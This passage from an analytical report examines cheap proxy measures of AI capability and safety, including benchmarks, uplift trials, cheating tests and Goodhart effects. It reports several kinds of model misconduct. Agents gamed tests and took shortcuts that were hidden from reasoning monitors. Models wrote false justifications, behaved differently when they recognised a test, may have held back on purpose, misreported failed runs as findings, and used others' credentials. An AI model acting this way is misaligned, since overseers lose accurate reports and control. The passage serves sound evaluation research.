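The index is probably better at comparing models that are further apart in ability. Models whose weights anyone can download struggled even with the well-defined tasks in October. The best of them scored 160 on the cybersecurity version of the index, compared with 171 for the leading models.

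The index's level can't be checked, because a score of 169 doesn't correspond to any amount of work done. Even the hand grades are easy to misread. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task behind the 65% average if a person had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. The report met some of the rubric's requirements, even though a reader who relied on it would have been worse off than with no report.

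Models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, which is also the easiest work to score with benchmarks. In November, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a good reason not to use them as graders.

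Scores from different rounds aren't strictly comparable because the set of tasks changes. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping mastered tasks keeps the test informative but holds the average down. With one more task at 100%, a model that averages 65% on 11 tasks would average 68%. An assessor tracking progress over time should keep a fixed set of tasks alongside the changing one.

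### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems that users reported in 12 open-source projects. A model writes a change to the code, called a patch, and automated tests check whether it works. In a real project, a maintainer would also read the patch before merging it into the main code.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares these two standards. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change.) METR paid four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI patches for 95 of the problems. The patches came from five models, the oldest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

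The maintainers would have merged only between a third and a half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and they accepted just 68% of those. It therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the models' pass rate on the automated tests was 35 percentage points higher than their acceptance rate before this adjustment, and 24 points higher after it.

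Dividing by 0.68 is the correction for sensitivity and specificity, with the maintainers as the imperfect judge. It assumes that they accept 68% of good patches and never accept a bad one. If they sometimes do accept bad patches, the true gap is larger. The 68% comes from only 47 patches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Over that range the gap would be roughly 16 to 29 points, so the tests clearly overstate how much of the code is ready to use.

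Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, faults a model could probably fix if someone pointed them out. Other patches passed the tests but didn't solve the problem or broke another part of the program. The tests showed the largest improvement between models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the maintainers' acceptance rate also rose sharply. But the tests showed little difference between two of the best models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which passed on 61 and 63 of the 95 problems, while the maintainers found much more wrong with the quality of GPT-5's code.

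The gap may also be growing. Adjusted acceptance rates rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test results, but this trend isn't significant at the 5% level. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference is only about 4 points a year and could easily be due to chance. In one of the three projects, adjusted acceptance rates for these models rose faster than test results.

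METR doesn't present the result as a limit on what models can do. Each model had one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise a patch after a maintainer's comments. The maintainers worked without their usual automated checks, which may have made them more cautious. But METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI patches. All five models are now more than a year old.

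The automated tests were much better at identifying bad code. Maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem for which the tests had rejected a valid patch. The true rate could be as high as 19%, but even that might be acceptable in a first screen. About 210 of the five models' 475 attempts at the 95 problems failed the tests. A project could discard those, leaving its maintainers with 44% fewer patches to review.

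This depends on tests that accept any correct solution. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that programmers often write tests for one particular fix, which can reject other fixes that work equally well. People had screened SWE-bench Verified for this problem, and an unscreened benchmark may reject far more good code.

Another approach is to build the maintainers' standards into the test. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) describes how the software company Cognition recruited more than 20 maintainers from 36 projects to write the criteria for its benchmark. On the hardest part, the best model at the time of publication, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4%. Those problems are deliberately difficult, so the score can't be compared with METR's figure. Cognition would still need maintainers to review some of the patches directly, because the criteria can omit things their writers didn't think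 of.

### Biology questions and a laboratory trial

Developers worry that AI could help untrained people do dangerous work in biology. The cheap way to measure this is to give novices questions and computer exercises, with and without AI. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and often brought them close to or above the level of human experts. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with AI, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. At a baseline of 5%, that interval corresponds to an accuracy between about 12% and 27%.

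Hong and colleagues ran a trial at the research organisation Active Site that instead measured whether 153 novices succeeded at hands-on laboratory work. (The lead author isn't the Hong who works at Epoch.) Each ratio below is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and computer exercises | about 5% | over 17% | about 3.5 (2.4–5.3) |
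| Core sequence of laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Growing cells, one of the tasks | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (about 0.97–1.60) |
| A typical laboratory task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |

The last row comes from a statistical model the researchers fitted after the trial, because so few people had finished the core sequence. It gives an 86% chance that AI helps with a typical task. Other results also point to some benefit. The AI group got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and its members succeeded in growing cells about six days earlier.

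So AI probably does help novices, as the question sets suggested, but the effect in the laboratory was much smaller. The two studies used different people and tasks, so the table can't show how much of the difference is due to the laboratory. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, possibly because watching someone's hands teaches things that a written answer can't and that a question set doesn't test.

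Participants used the leading models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered in mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. All three companies have released several generations since. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and three Gemini 4 models from one ten-day period. It also notes that Anthropic offers a version with fewer biology safeguards, Mythos 5.2, only to organisations it has verified. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how much current models would help, with or without safeguards. Rising scores on question sets don't show this either, because nobody knows how much laboratory success improves with a given rise in scores.

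### Validating harmless stand-in tasks

Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon in order to see whether AI helps. They have to use harmless tasks that need similar skills, as the laboratory trial did, and hope that the results carry over. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a way to check this. Their main measure is the uplift ratio, the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people without it:

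U = performance with AI / performance without AI

Researchers would first describe many tasks along the same dimensions and calculate how similar each pair is. They would then test whether results on a stand-in task predict results on other harmless tasks within a chosen range of similarity. If the predictions are accurate enough, researchers may extend them to less similar tasks, including the dangerous ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, as an example threshold, an out-of-sample R² above 0.25, which means that the predictions account for more than a quarter of the variation in cases that weren't used to fit them.

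This is stricter in one respect than requiring a correlation of 0.5, although 0.5 squared is 0.25, because out-of-sample R² also penalizes predictions that are consistently too high or too low, which correlation ignores. Suppose the results on a set of tasks have a standard deviation of 8 points, and every prediction is exactly 10 points too high. The correlation is 1, but R² is 1 − 10²/8², or −0.56, because predicting the average for every task would have given smaller errors.

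An R² of 0.25 still leaves large errors. Suppose a regulator will allow the release of a model if its uplift ratio on a dangerous task is below 5, and the stand-in predicts a ratio of 2. Ratios are easier to handle as logarithms, and the difference between the logarithms of 5 and 2 is 0.92. If log ratios have a standard deviation of 0.8 across tasks, the typical prediction error is 0.8 × √(1 − R²). With normally distributed errors, the risk of a wrong release is:

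| Out-of-sample R² | Typical error in the log ratio | Chance that the true ratio is above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.69 | 9% |
| 0.50 | 0.57 | 5% |
| 0.75 | 0.40 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 0.25 | under 0.1% |

A regulator wouldn't accept a 9% chance of such a mistake for a weapon that could kill thousands of people. An R² of 0.25 is high enough to decide which models to put through an expensive trial first, but far too low to clear a model without one.

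The figure is also hard to estimate. If researchers observe a correlation of 0.5 across 30 tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.17 to 0.73, which corresponds to an R² between 0.03 and 0.53. They should therefore require the lower end of the interval, not just the estimate, to exceed the bar.

The last step, from harmless tasks to dangerous ones, is the weakest. A stand-in may predict results on similar harmless tasks well but fail on a dangerous task that needs a skill none of them involves. Researchers can't test that directly, but they can measure how quickly predictions get worse as harmless tasks become less similar to the stand-in. If R² falls from 0.6 for the most similar tasks to 0.1 for tasks as different from the stand-in as the dangerous one is, they shouldn't use the stand-in to predict results on the dangerous task.

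The uplift ratio is unreliable in small studies when almost nobody succeeds without help. If no one in the control group succeeds, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that AI has given people a completely new ability. But a small control group can easily have no successes by chance. If 3% of people could do a task unaided, a control group of 20 would have a 54% chance of no successes, and a single success in the AI group would then make the ratio infinite.

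Vaccaro and colleagues also want trials to be large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would cause concern, such as a fivefold one. If the threshold is fivefold, the laboratory trial was reassuring about the models of mid-2025, because the intervals for both the core sequence and a typical task end at 2.62. The trial is less reassuring for someone who would worry about a doubling, which those intervals don't rule out.

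Because trials take months, the proposal includes a formula to forecast a new model's uplift from its scores on benchmarks, BM₁, BM₂ and so on:

U ≈ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Researchers would fit the weights β on earlier trials and save new trials for spot checks and for models with a high forecast. This plan is sensible in principle, but each trial gives only one data point for the fit. With three trials and three benchmarks, the formula would normally fit perfectly whatever the results were, as the formula for English hospitals did before it failed on later ones. As with any screen, the spot checks should also include some randomly chosen models with low forecasts.

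### Questionnaires and what agents do

A model's disposition, or what it tends to do rather than what it can do, is even harder to test directly. Many benchmarks therefore describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. One question in TrustLLM, a widely cited benchmark of this kind, casts the model as a babysitter and gives it a choice between exposing the child to something potentially lethal and keeping the child safe and entertained.

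Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that a model's questionnaire answers don't show how an AI agent would behave. Anyone who uses them to predict an agent's behaviour assumes that the answers match what the model does once developers connect it to tools, memory and other software (a scaffold). They also assume that the model's behaviour in a few situations carries over to all the others that matter.

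They mainly dispute the first assumption. An agent differs from a model answering a questionnaire in its inputs, its possible actions, its interactions with its surroundings, and how it processes information. Their example of the difference in inputs is a model that is about to be replaced. In the questionnaire, the model reads that the company will retire it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and then has to say whether it would. A real agent in the same position would see messages about lunch, a fire safety policy and a cheerful email about a software update. It would have to work out that the update meant its own replacement, and nobody would present copying itself as one of two options.

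Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give reasons why cheap tests and direct assessment might differ, but they call their case preliminary and the question an open empirical one. Some evidence supports them. Among the 18 models that Wang and colleagues tested, a model's skill at recognising harmless records of agents' actions had almost no correlation with how safely it behaved as an agent. The Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter cites a 2025 experiment by Gu and colleagues, in which a minor change in a question's format often changed which option four leading models preferred. An answer that depends on the format is unlikely to predict behaviour in a setting as different as an agent's.

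The newsletter also suggests that questionnaires may partly measure how well a model guesses what the questioner wants. One question in a benchmark of concern for animals is whether to choose an elephant trek or an elephant sanctuary on a trip to Thailand. In its written reasoning, DeepSeek v3 described this as a common dilemma and inferred that the user probably wanted help with an ethical choice. An agent booking a whole holiday might not consider the elephants at all.

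If the newsletter is right, models that are good at inferring a puzzle-maker's intentions should also do well on the animal questions. It found a modest correlation between scores on the animal benchmark and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of logic puzzles, but calls this weak evidence. Only six models had scores on both, too few for even a correlation of 0.8 to be statistically significant, and the correlation may just reflect newer models being better at both.

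The best argument for questionnaires is that models may have a general disposition that affects everything they do. The newsletter acknowledges research in which training a model to write insecure code also made it behave like a villain in unrelated conversations. If a model's behaviour in different settings is linked this closely, its answers to simple questions could indicate how it behaves elsewhere. But the researchers measured the change in simple conversations, so their work doesn't show that the link extends to how models act as agents.

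An assessor could also use a questionnaire to flag systems with little effort, but not to clear them. A model that chose to endanger the child would deserve immediate inspection, however artificial the question, but the safe answer is so obvious that an assessor learns almost nothing from it. Some uses of questionnaires don't depend on behaviour. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, for example, exempt tests of whether a model can predict people's moral judgements, because the answers directly demonstrate the ability being measured.

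Psychologists face the same problem with personality questionnaires and solve it by checking whether people who describe themselves as outgoing behave that way. Researchers could do the same with AI by putting a set of dilemmas to several dozen models as questions, building the same dilemmas into realistic agent tasks, and correlating the models' answers with their behavior. Building the agent tasks would take a lot of work, but researchers would need to do it only once to learn whether the answers predict behavior.

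### Automated tests of cheating

Other automated tests give an agent a task and record what it does, which is closer to the behaviour of interest. CheatBench, which the Center for AI Safety developed, measures how often agents take dishonest shortcuts such as looking up a hidden answer key. The security company Gray Swan has a similar test with 25 scenarios. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* and TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* report these cheating rates:

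| Model | CheatBench | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 4.1% |
| Gemini | 75% | 10% or more (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| Grok | 78% | 10% or more (Grok 4.7) |

Claude Opus 5.5 cheated far less often than Gemini and Grok in both tests, although the tests may not have used the same versions of those two models. Opus cheated almost three times as often on CheatBench as on the other test. Neither test is necessarily wrong, because the rate depends on how tempting the scenarios are and on the instructions. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that telling an agent to do its own work can sometimes reduce cheating. A company that gives such instructions might therefore see less cheating than there was in either test.

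Small differences between models mean little on a test with 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's test, at 0.8%. If every scenario counts equally, a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, so a single scenario could account for the whole difference between Astra and Opus.

The agreement between the two tests is encouraging, but both use staged opportunities to cheat, and a model that recognised them as tests could behave well in both. Comparing the rates with real use would be a stronger check, and it wouldn't need an enormous sample. If the true rates in customers' work were 4.1% for one model and 0.8% for another, reviewers would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by reading about 340 real tasks per model in which the agent had a chance to cheat. Finding those tasks would be harder than reading them,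 because a developer's logs don't label the chances to cheat that an agent didn't take. Reviewers would also need enough access to recognise shortcuts that the agent had concealed.

Automated review of finished work has had mixed results compared with human review. OpenAI's grader for GDPval agreed with experts almost as often as the experts agreed with each other, but GPT-5.6 Sol missed some of the tampering in the transcripts from the Hugging Face breach. The grader compared two pieces of work side by side, while Sol had to search a large set of records for something other agents had falsified. Good results on the first kind of task don't guarantee good results on the second.

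### Where cheap measures got the order or the level right

Cheap tests were best at ranking models roughly, especially when the models were far apart. None consistently gave the right level of performance for new models. The closest were the coding tests' failing verdicts, which maintainers almost always confirmed. In the study of medical chatbots, tests with simulated patients predicted neither the ranking nor the level of performance for naming the patient's condition.

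| Cheap measure | Direct measure | Order | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic judge, Remote Labor Index | Human graders | Right for the new models | More than twice too high for new models |
| Epoch AI's index | Hand-graded staff work | Missed a 17-point gap between the two leaders | No common scale |
| Automated coding tests | Project maintainers | Right about the largest improvement; missed GPT-5's weaker code quality | About 24 points too high, but failing results were nearly always right |
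| Biology questions, with and without AI | Success in the laboratory | Probably right that AI helps | Ratio of about 3.5, against 1.4 |
| Simulated patients, naming a condition | Members of the public | Wrong: no useful relation across scenarios | 60.7%, against under 34.5% |
| Judging records of agents' actions | Safe behaviour as an agent, in a benchmark | Wrong: almost no correlation | No common scale |

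## What happens when someone optimises for the proxy

An index that correlates well with inspection results can stop correlating with them as soon as people act on it. If a high score lets a developer skip an inspection, the developer has a reason to raise the score, and some ways of raising it leave the system no safer.

The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in *Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience* (1975), writing that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once "pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He was thinking of relationships between money and interest rates that guided British policy in the early 1970s and soon broke down. Most people now know Goodhart's law in a looser wording by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who warned in 1997 that measures stop being good when people turn them into targets. The original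 is more useful to an assessor, because calibrating a proxy depends on this kind of statistical regularity.

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, warns that a symptom alone doesn't identify why a proxy has failed. An assessor needs to know the cause, because retesting a system will correct a lucky score but not the score of a model that recognises the test.

### Choosing the highest scores

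When people pick the systems with the best scores, an index overstates how safe those systems are, even if nobody games it. Suppose the index has a correlation of 0.7 with true safety. Each standard deviation on the index then predicts 0.7 standard deviations of safety, so a system two standard deviations above average on the index should be only 1.4 above average in safety. The rest of its high score comes from luck or from something irrelevant that the index picks up. The gap grows with the score, so the top system of 400 will typically be about 3 standard deviations above average on the index and 2.1 in safety.

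A calibrated formula already allows for this, but not for selection that the developer carries out in private. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a chatbot, all of which answer 80% of requests safely, and tests each on 100 requests. The scores will vary with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best of the 20 will average between 87 and 88. The developer can truthfully publish that score, but the same version would score about 80 on a new set of requests. Screens for harmful training data have a similar weakness, because someone who can keep trying may eventually produce harmful data that passes.

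### Working on what the test measures

Developers can weaken a correlation even more by improving only what the index measures. Suppose a regulator announces that any system scoring above 90 can skip inspection. The developers of the five invented systems from the first section then train them on questions like those in the index until each scores above 90, and change nothing else.

| System | Index before | Index after | Inspection score, unchanged |
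|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 93 | 32 |
| B | 60 | 96 | 37 |
| C | 70 | 91 | 36 |
| D | 80 | 92 | 39 |
| E | 90 | 93 | 56 |

The Pearson correlation falls from 0.85 to exactly zero. The old regression line now predicts an average inspection score of 51.5, while the true average is still 40.

A developer can raise the index at the expense of safety without any dishonesty. Suppose safety has two equally important parts, only one of which the index measures, and *h* hours of work on either part improve it by 2√h points. Splitting 100 hours evenly improves both parts by about 14 points. Spending all 100 hours on the measured part raises the index by 20 points, but raises average safety by only 10 points instead of 14.

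An AI model can also game a test by itself. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes METR's attempt to estimate the length of coding task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete in half of its attempts. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Excluding the cheating attempts removed some of the most informative tasks and made the estimate too uncertain to use. METR didn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement.

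Users' reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra may reflect a milder version of this problem. Zvi reports that the model did extremely well on benchmarks but received mostly negative feedback. He thinks it is good at producing what an AI grader will like. However, people who comment on a new model aren't a random sample of users, and several who use it for mathematics were enthusiastic.

### Google's penalty on written reasoning

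Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this text, or have another model read it, to check whether the model is cheating. The text is a proxy indicator, and an accident at Google showed what can happen when training optimises it.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often the model used related words, fell by 61%. Signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

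If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the signs of them, there were these changes for every 100 shortcuts at the start:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

The model was taking more shortcuts and leaving four times as many unmentioned, yet anyone who judged it by its vocabulary would have seen a large improvement. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty was probably the cause. It was a small run and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

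Written reasoning is incomplete even without such a penalty. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Models that Anthropic rewarded for choosing wrong answers suggested by the hints often wrote false justifications for those answers.

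A reader may also find such justifications convincing. In a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of rule-breaking by GPT-6 Astra and missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, but 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's system card, which reports the model's test results, doesn't explain the difference or give the number of records. The institute warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. In other experiments that Exame mentions, reading the reasoning exposed problems that a monitor had missed, so it would be a mistake to stop reading it.

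### Models that recognise a test

Choosing lucky scores and training on the test both affect what developers submit. A model may also behave differently in the test than in ordinary use, which affects even an honest developer. People usually fear that a model will behave better when its input looks like a test, as drivers do near a speed camera.

The best recent evidence points the other way. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a November study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who compared six models' behaviour in a safety test with similar cases from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The test measured whether models respect warnings. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models wrote that they suspected a test in 57.0–83.7% of test attempts, compared with 4.6–23.5% of real cases.

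A model's belief about the purpose of the test seems to have mattered more than whether it noticed the test. The models succeeded in 61.3% of the attempts in which they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of those in which they thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material. A model that expects such instructions may well treat a genuine warning as a trick. The researchers matched test cases to real ones only approximately, and Exame adds that the figures count only suspicions that the models stated.

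An experiment at Anthropic also found worse behaviour under grading. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. On safety tests unrelated to hacking or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary version. But when the researchers told it they would grade its work and made the grader visible, it would help with things it normally refused.

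Newer models seem to recognise tests more often. GPT-6.2 Astra's system card, which Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of test awareness than in GPT-6 Astra, and similar scores on most alignment tests. The similar scores could mean that the newer model behaves the same as the old one, or that it is reacting differently to the tests. In biology, OpenAI's own high-level tests showed a slight decline, while the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements. Zvi suspects the model was holding back, but the conflicting results don't prove it. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi also finds much higher test awareness in Google's new model, with mixed evidence about its effect.

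According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledges that its measures of test awareness are imperfect and that its models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect.

### Why an old calibration fails on a test-aware model

In the Codex study, the gap between performance in the test and in use varied greatly across the six models, so an assessor could not correct the test scores by adding the same number of points to each. Someone who measured a gap of 10 points on one model and applied it to the model with a gap of 37 would be 27 points out.

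The gap between test scores and behaviour in real use can also change from one generation of models to the next, even if behaviour in real use stays the same. Suppose two models behave safely in 95% of the cases they recognise as tests and in 80% of all other cases, and that they never mistake ordinary use for a test. The older model recognises 20% of test cases, so its score is 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 80 = 83%. The newer one recognises 90% and scores 93.5%. An assessor who calibrated the test on the older model would subtract 3 points from the newer model's score and predict that it behaves safely in 90.5% of real cases, when the true figure is still 80%.

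The test may still rank models usefully. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that, in the Codex study, models with better test scores also tended to respect warnings more often in real use. This is a good reason to keep using the test to decide which models to examine first. The same post warns that a setting that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next, so the ranking needs rechecking too.

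### The heart drugs that raised deaths

Medicine has explicit rules for when a proxy may replace the outcome that matters, partly because mistakes have killed people. In the 1980s, doctors often gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular extra heartbeats. Patients with more of these beats were more likely to die, so suppressing them seemed likely to save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this assumption. It assigned patients to a drug or a placebo only after a drug had suppressed their extra beats, so the proxy had already improved. Echt, Liebson and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (1991). After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking a drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). That is about one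 extra death for every 21 patients treated.

The original correlation was real, but the drugs evidently also harmed the heart in a way that counting extra beats didn't reveal. A correlation among patients who hadn't taken the drugs couldn't have shown this harm.

### Prentice's criteria and the German thresholds

The statistician Ross Prentice set out what a replacement would have to satisfy in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989). A surrogate endpoint is a proxy that stands in for the true outcome of a trial. Statisticians usually state Prentice's criteria as four conditions, with *Z* for the treatment, *S* for the proxy and *T* for the true outcome:

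| Condition | In symbols | The same condition for an AI safety index |
|---|---|---|
| The treatment affects the proxy | P(S given Z) ≠ P(S) | A new kind of safety training changes index scores |
| The treatment affects the outcome | P(T given Z) ≠ P(T) | The training changes inspection results |
| The proxy is related to the outcome | P(T given S) ≠ P(T) | Index scores help to predict inspection results |
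| The proxy captures the treatment's whole effect | P(T given S and Z) = P(T given S) | Among systems with the same index score, those with and without the training do equally well under inspection |

Ordinary calibration deals only with the third row. The drugs tested in CAST did not meet the condition in the last row. If suppressing extra heartbeats had captured their whole effect, fewer of the patients taking them should have died.

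An assessor can check that condition by adding the treatment to the regression:

inspection score = a + b × index score + c × treatment

Here the treatment is 1 for systems with the new training and 0 for the others, and *c* should be zero. A small study can easily fail to detect a harmful *c*, and even a large study of one treatment provides little evidence about the next treatment.

Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), which assesses the benefits of medical treatments, therefore wants evidence from several trials. It compares the treatments' effects on the proxy with their effects on the outcome, and calculates the correlation *R* between the two sets of effects. Its 2011 report *Validity of surrogate endpoints in oncology* gives these thresholds for reliable studies:

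| 95% confidence interval for R | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Lower limit at least 0.85 | The proxy is valid |
| Upper limit at most 0.7 | The proxy is not valid |
| Anything else | Unclear |

In an unclear case, a proxy may still be usable if a treatment changes it so much that some benefit to patients is very likely, even allowing for the uncertainty.

This is a very high standard. By the usual formula for a correlation's margin of error, a proxy with an observed *R* of 0.95 would need about 15 trials to pass, and one with an *R* of 0.9 about 86. The correlation of 0.7 that earlier sections used for screening would not qualify a proxy as a replacement, no matter how many trials there were.

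### What the same evidence would look like for AI

For AI, the equivalent of a drug trial is to take copies of one model, change each copy in a different way, and then measure both the index and the inspection result. An unchanged copy serves as the control, and the inspectors shouldn't know which copy they are grading. Here are invented results for six changes:

| Change to the model | Gain on the index | Gain under inspection |
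|---|---|---|
| Practice on published test questions | 18 | 1 |
| Training to refuse plainly harmful requests | 15 | 2 |
| A filter that blocks dangerous answers | 10 | 9 |
| Training on disguised harmful requests | 8 | 7 |
| Longer safety instructions | 6 | 3 |
| Removing dangerous material from the training data | 3 | 8 |

Every change improves both scores, so a developer testing any one of them would conclude that the index works. But the correlation between the two columns is −0.67, because the changes that raise the index most do little for safety. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.96 to 0.31. Even with only six changes, the index would fail the German test because the interval's upper limit is below 0.7.

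Testing fifteen changes and a control would take at least 16 inspections, which would cost at least $320,000 at the $20,000 per inspection assumed earlier. Noisy inspections would need repeating. The changes should include those developers are most likely to use to raise their scores. The assessor should also repeat some of the changes on other developers' models, since a result from one model may not apply to the rest.

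Published studies usually supply only part of this evidence. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports a training experiment with Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which models read and reasoned about rules against deception before acting. OpenAI's o3 model withheld or distorted relevant information in 13% of test cases before the training and 0.4% after it. OpenAI cautions that the models may also have become better at recognising tests. The training therefore improved the proxy, but it is uncertain how much behaviour improved outside the tests. The evidence from Google's accidental penalty is more complete because the researchers measured both the model's words and signs of what it did, and the two moved in opposite directions.

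### Defences and their limits

Hidden and rotated questions make it harder to train on a test. An assessor can write 400 questions, randomly choose half to publish and keep the rest secret. If a system passes 92% of the published questions and 80% of the hidden ones, the 12-point gap has a margin of error of about 7 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Some benchmarks, such as LiveBench, instead draw new questions from recent sources. Rotation also lets an assessor replace questions that have become too easy. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks no longer separated the top models well.

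Keeping the test questions secret doesn't stop a developer from practising on similar ones, and the developer can learn a little about the hidden set from every score the assessor returns. A developer who can submit 20 versions can still choose the one that scored highest by luck, so the assessor should limit submissions and use new questions for the final decision. Hiding the questions also doesn't prevent a model from detecting that it is being tested.

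**Unannounced inspection** prevents the developer from making special preparations. An inspector can open an ordinary customer account and examine the public version without warning. As with random checks of cleared systems, the developer can't rely on a good score to avoid inspection. But an ordinary account gives no access to internal records or unreleased models, and the model may still detect that a task is artificial even if the developer doesn't know about the inspection.

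Keeping an indicator out of training preserves its value as independent evidence. Google says, in a passage Zvi quotes, that it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their results as a training signal. The accidental penalty shows that developers need technical checks as well as good intentions to follow such a rule. Developers can also optimise against an indicator indirectly. OpenAI tracks signs of misbehaviour during training and uses them to decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. This is a sensible precaution, but a developer that keeps only the runs with few warnings may also favour models whose misbehaviour the monitors miss. It's best to reserve at least one indicator that nobody consults until all such choices are final.

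The most direct check on test awareness is to compare how models behave in tests and in real use. If models respect warnings about half the time, around 390 cases from each setting give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. The cases need to be similar, and the company needs a lawful way to examine its users' conversations.

Finding rare failures takes far more data. Transformer reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to about once in 400 coding tasks from OpenAI employees' work. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to read about 1,200 such tasks to be 95% sure of seeing an example, or 300,000 if the failure happened once in 100,000 tasks. Monitors can do most of the reading, but they miss some failures. Safeguards that block a dangerous action also hide what the model would have done next.

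OpenAI also tests a new model by replaying real conversations, with another model imitating the responses of software tools. This allows a fair comparison between models before release, but a mistake in an imitated response can reveal to the new model that the situation isn't real.

OpenAI gives AI agents a large amount of computing power to search for misbehaviour that is too rare or dangerous to wait for. The agents change the task after each attempt, and have caught models using other people's credentials and replacing lost records with invented ones. Because the agents search for the worst cases, an assessor can't use their results to estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. But the assessor can turn each failure the agents find into a new test, then check that test against real use before adding it to the index.

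## How AI developers and laws use cheap triggers

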